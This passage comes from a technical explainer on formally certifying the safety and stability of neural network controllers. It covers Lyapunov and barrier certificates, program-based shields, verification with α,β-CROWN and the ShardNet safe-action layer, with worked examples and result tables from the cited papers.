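After n steps, V is at most (1 − κ)^n times its starting value, so the state converges to the target. A larger κ guarantees faster convergence but shrinks the region that V can certify. With κ = 0.1, the one-neuron plant meets the second condition only up to |x| ≈ 3.98, although its runs converge from anywhere below 4.9995.

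A barrier certificate proves safety without convergence. It is a function E with three properties:

1. E is positive in every unsafe state.
2. E is zero or negative in every starting state.
3. E never rises from one step to the next.

A run that starts with E ≤ 0 can then never reach an unsafe state. If the one-neuron plant starts with |x| ≤ 3 and the unsafe states are those with |x| > 4.5, E = x² − 16 is negative on the starting states and positive on the unsafe ones. The third condition fails beyond |x| = 5, but it only has to hold where E ≤ 0. The barrier functions behind safety filters use the same idea with the sign reversed. A filter enforces the condition during operation, whereas a certificate proves in advance that a fixed controller always meets it.

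### Proving a program instead of the network

In 2019, neural network verifiers could not prove that a network in a closed loop would stay safe for all time. In *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019) therefore proved the safety of a simple program that imitates the network, and used that program as a shield.

For the pendulum, the program outputs a weighted sum of the angle η and the angular velocity ω. The search starts with both coefficients at zero. Each round shifts them by a small random amount in both directions, simulates the two resulting programs and moves towards the one whose actions are closer to the network's, with a large penalty for unsafe states. One search produced the controller −12.05η − 5.87ω.

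The next step is to find a barrier certificate, E, for the program. E is a polynomial, usually of degree 4, and a solver looks for coefficients that meet the three conditions. The solver uses sum-of-squares programming, which proves that a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares.

If the solver finds no certificate, the method picks a starting state, halves the set of starting states around it and tries again with a new program. Once the solver finds a certificate, the method looks for a starting state that the certificate does not cover. This state is the counterexample for the next round, though it need not be unsafe. The result is a program with branches, each with its own certificate.

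Zhu and colleagues illustrate the loop with a Duffing oscillator, a spring that stiffens as it stretches, with position x and velocity y. The certificate for the first program, 0.39x − 1.41y, did not cover the starting state x = 2.249, y = 2. The certificate for a second program, 0.88x − 2.34y, covered that state, and together the two covered every starting state. The loop is not guaranteed to end, because the set of starting states can keep shrinking.

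At run time, the shield works as a Simplex architecture. The program is the backup controller, and the states the certificates cover are the recoverable region.

Zhu and colleagues tested 15 systems, each in 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps. Failures are violations by the unshielded network, and interventions are totals over all runs.

| System | Variables | Failures | Interventions | Overhead | Synthesis time |
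|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven simpler systems | 2–4 | 0 | 0 | 2.0–8.7% | 41–168 s |
| Quadcopter | 2 | 182 | 185 | 6.4% | 67 s |
| Pendulum, limit of 23° | 2 | 60 | 65 | 9.7% | 1,107 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 47 | 1,799 | 5.6% | 998 s |
| Self-driving car | 4 | 61 | 236 | 4.7% | 185 s |
| Lane keeping | 4 | 36 | 64 | 8.7% | 183 s |
| Line of four cars | 8 | 8 | 8 | 3.2% | 609 s |
| Line of eight cars | 16 | 40 | 1,080 | 6.1% | 1,217 s |
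| Oscillator with filter | 18 | 371 | 93,703 | 21.3% | 618 s |

The shields prevented all the failures. Even for the oscillator, they intervened in less than 2 per cent of the 5 million decisions, and 74 per cent of those interventions stopped an action that was actually unsafe. The network was still worth keeping because the program alone was slower at every task, averaging 1,913 steps to settle the cart-pole, compared with 681 for the shielded network.

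This kind of shield is also quick to replace when the plant changes. After the pendulum's mass increased by 0.3 kg, a larger network failed in 77 of 1,000 runs. Synthesizing a new shield took 581 seconds, while training a network of that size took at least 1,500.

The degree of the polynomial limits the method. A polynomial of degree 4 has 15 coefficients in two variables and 4,845 in 16 variables. At degree 8, a polynomial in 16 variables has about 735,000. For the line of eight cars, verification took 173 seconds at degree 2 and 540 seconds at degree 4, but found no certificate within two hours at degree 8. For the pendulum, polynomials of degree 2 were too simple to yield any certificate.

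The guarantee applies to a simplified model of the plant. Zhu and colleagues replace continuous motion with steps of 0.01 seconds, using the same approximation as CLIPPER, and replace functions such as the sine with polynomials. They acknowledge that the step approximation can be poor for strongly nonlinear plants.

### Training a network together with its certificate

Better verifiers later made it possible to check certificates for the network itself. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, train a controller and its Lyapunov function at the same time and then verify both with α,β-CROWN. The Lyapunov function can also be a network:

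V(x) = |φ(x) − φ(x*)| + ‖(εI + RᵀR)(x − x*)‖₁.

Here x* is the target state, φ is the trained network, R is a trained matrix, I is the identity matrix, ε is a small positive number and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. Both terms are zero at the target, and the second is positive everywhere else. The first Lyapunov condition therefore holds for any φ and R that training produces, and the verifier only has to prove that V decreases.

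α,β-CROWN checks conditions over boxes, but a set of states with V < ρ can have almost any shape. Earlier methods required V to fall throughout a box and then kept the largest set of the form V < ρ that fitted inside it. For the one-neuron plant and the box |x| ≤ 6, this approach fails completely, because V rises beyond |x| = 5.

Yang and colleagues instead check that every state x in the box meets at least one of two conditions:

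- V(x) ≥ ρ, so the state lies outside the region to be certified.
- V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), and x′ is still in the box.

The certified region is the part of the box where V < ρ. With κ = 0.1, the one-neuron plant passes this test for any ρ up to about 15.8. The method finds the largest provable ρ by bisection, repeatedly testing the midpoint between a ρ that passed and one that failed.

The new test also certifies more of the box. In one of the paper's examples, each step multiplies a two-dimensional state by 0.9, and V is the sum of the squared coordinates. Every state in the square with coordinates between −1 and 1 converges, but the older approach certifies only the unit disc, which covers 79 per cent of the square. In six dimensions, the corresponding ball fills 8 per cent of the cube.

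Earlier methods ran a slow, exact solver in every round of training to look for violations. Yang and colleagues instead use gradient search, which starts from many points at once and moves each in the direction that increases the violation. They train on the violations it finds, with an extra reward for covering chosen states. They also penalize large weights, which makes the networks easier to verify. They run the full verification only after training.

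| System | What the controller observes | Variables in the proof | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Full state | 2 | 33 s |
| Vehicle following a path | Full state | 2 | 39 s |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | Full state | 6 | 1.1 h |
| Pendulum | Angle only | 4 | 94 s |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | Six lidar distances | 8 | 8.9 h |

In the last two cases a third network, the observer, estimates the full state from the readings, so the proof must cover the estimation errors as well as the state. The lidar quadrotor only has to hold its height, so it has fewer state variables. Yang and colleagues describe these as the first formally certified neural controllers that work from partial observations. However, they assume that the readings are exact and that only the starting state is uncertain, so the guarantee doesn't cover sensor noise.

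The angle-only pendulum also has a weak motor, which can produce at most a third of the torque needed to hold the rod horizontal. If the rod is at rest more than about 19 degrees from upright, the motor cannot push it straight back up. Earlier certified controllers could use more than 24 times as much torque.

Yang and colleagues plot the proved regions to compare their sizes. For the fully observed pendulum and the path-following vehicle, their region contains every competing method's region and extends beyond it. They could not verify the older condition for either quadrotor task, because gradient search kept finding violations during training.

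### A general recipe for certificates

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) is a tutorial on this approach for control engineers. The engineer writes the plant, the controller and the certificate as a single computation and states the condition as an inequality over a box. α,β-CROWN then checks the inequality by branch and bound, as it does for a network alone.

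For continuous motion, the rate of change of V replaces the difference between two steps:

∇V(x) · f(x, π(x)) ≤ −κV(x),

where f gives the plant's motion and π is the controller. Two complications arise. Close to the target, V and its rate of change are both almost zero, and the verifier's bounds are rarely tight enough to show that V still falls. The method therefore leaves out a small set V < c₁ and proves the condition only between c₁ and a larger value c₂. The box also needs its own check, which is that the motion never points outwards on any part of its surface where V ≤ c₂. Together these conditions prove that every run from the larger set enters the small one in finite time and stays there. They do not prove that it reaches the target exactly.

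The recipe can include disturbances. Suppose a disturbance can raise V by at most v per step, so that V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + v. If v ≤ κρ, a run that starts with V ≤ ρ never exceeds ρ, because (1 − κ)ρ + κρ = ρ. Disturbances reduce the region that can be certified. For example, if a disturbance can push the state of the one-neuron plant by up to 0.2 per step, the largest interval around zero that the state never leaves shrinks from just under 5 on each side to just under 4.

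Li and colleagues also recommend using the verifier during training. Its bounds are differentiable, so training can adjust the networks' weights to improve them directly. This method, called certified training, divides the box into parts and splits any part whose bound remains too loose. For the planar quadrotor, it produced a model five times faster to verify than one trained only on violations.

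### A constraint inside the network

All these methods can end with a controller that fails verification. *ShardNet* (Chung and Kousik, 2026) avoids this by adding a final layer to the controller that allows only safe actions. The method starts from a set of states that some controller can keep invariant, given as a union of polyhedra (shapes with flat sides). It then uses the plant's equations to calculate which actions keep the next state inside this set. These actions also form a union of polyhedra, which changes with the current state.

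The final layer works in three steps:

1. The base network proposes an action.
2. If the action is unsafe, a second network estimates its distance from each polyhedron of safe actions.
3. A quadratic program moves the action to the nearest point of the polyhedron with the smallest estimate.

Suppose the one-neuron plant has a new controller whose action u ranges from −1 to 1, so that x′ = 1.2x + u. The state must stay between −4 and 4 and avoid an obstacle between −0.3 and 0.3. At x = 0.5, the safe actions are those from −0.3 to 1, which keep the state to the right of the obstacle, and those from −1 to −0.9, which take it past the obstacle in one step. If the network proposes −0.7, the nearest safe action is −0.9. A bad distance estimate might lead to −0.3 instead, which would change the controller's behaviour, but −0.3 is also safe. The guarantee therefore holds for any weights in either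 network, even before training.

This layer does the same job as a shield that uses projection, but training takes the correction into account because the gradients pass through the quadratic program. Earlier layers of this kind could enforce only convex constraints, so they could not handle sets with a gap in the middle.

Chung and Kousik tested ShardNet on a double integrator, a mass that moves along a line and whose acceleration is the control action. In the first test, a small network had to imitate a given controller without leaving a region made of two polyhedra.

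| Method | Average squared difference from the given controller | Stays in the region |
|---|---|---|
| Training without constraints | 0.000008 | No |
| Repair after training | 0.8 | Yes |
| ShardNet | 0.3 | Yes |

The given controller breaks the constraint, so a safe network cannot match it exactly. The repair method, from earlier work by the same researchers, has to balance safety against imitating the controller, while ShardNet only has to imitate it.

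ShardNet still needs an invariant set, and finding one is often the hardest part. In the second test, Chung and Kousik learned the set as a ReLU network that assigns each state-action pair a value, where zero or less means safe. An earlier method trains such a network further whenever a quick check finds a possible violation, even a false alarm, and each correction tends to shrink the safe set. Chung and Kousik confirm each violation with an exact solver before training on it. Their verified set was three times as large and took 113 training rounds instead of 444.

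They then ran ShardNet controllers from 3,000 starting points for 10 steps each. No run broke a constraint with either verified set. With an unverified set, 0.67 per cent of runs violated the safety constraint, and 0.17 per cent reached a state with no permitted action.

Invariance requires next values to be zero or less, but the final check of the learned set only rules out values above a small positive tolerance. A value between zero and the tolerance would violate invariance and still pass the check, and the final layer often moves actions to exactly this boundary.

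### When training finds a certificate and verification rejects it

A certificate can pass every test and still be wrong. Suppose training produces the candidate ρ = 25 for the one-neuron plant, which corresponds to |x| < 5. In that region, only states with |x| above 4.9995 violate the condition that V must fall. They make up about 0.009 per cent of the interval, so 1,000 random tests have about a 91 per cent chance of all passing. But a run that starts at 4.9999 drifts outwards and never returns.

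Gradient search finds such states more reliably than random tests, but it can't prove that none are left. Chung and Kousik warn that repairing a learned set isn't guaranteed to succeed, because correcting the violations found may create new ones elsewhere.

The verification code can also contain errors. Yang and colleagues found that an earlier method, DITL, had skipped parts of the box when it checked a six-variable aircraft model. After DITL's developers corrected the code, the method could no longer verify the model.

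A rejected certificate does not prove that the controller is unsafe either. The shape of V may not fit the states from which the controller succeeds, κ may be too large, or the verifier's bounds may be too loose. Zhu and colleagues' pendulum certificate covers much less than the permitted range of angles and speeds, and they presume that the remaining states could lead to a fall. However, the degree-4 certificate probably excluded some safe states, because interventions fell from 40,542 to 30,787 when they raised the polynomial's degree to 8.

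The number of variables remains the main obstacle. Yang and colleagues report that earlier methods for neural Lyapunov functions handled at most four variables, and their largest proof covers eight. A full quadrotor model has 12 even without an observer. Zhu and colleagues reached 18, but they verified a linear program instead of a network. ShardNet has so far controlled only plants with two state variables, and even for these its learned safe sets consisted of 5,325 to 13,251 polyhedra.
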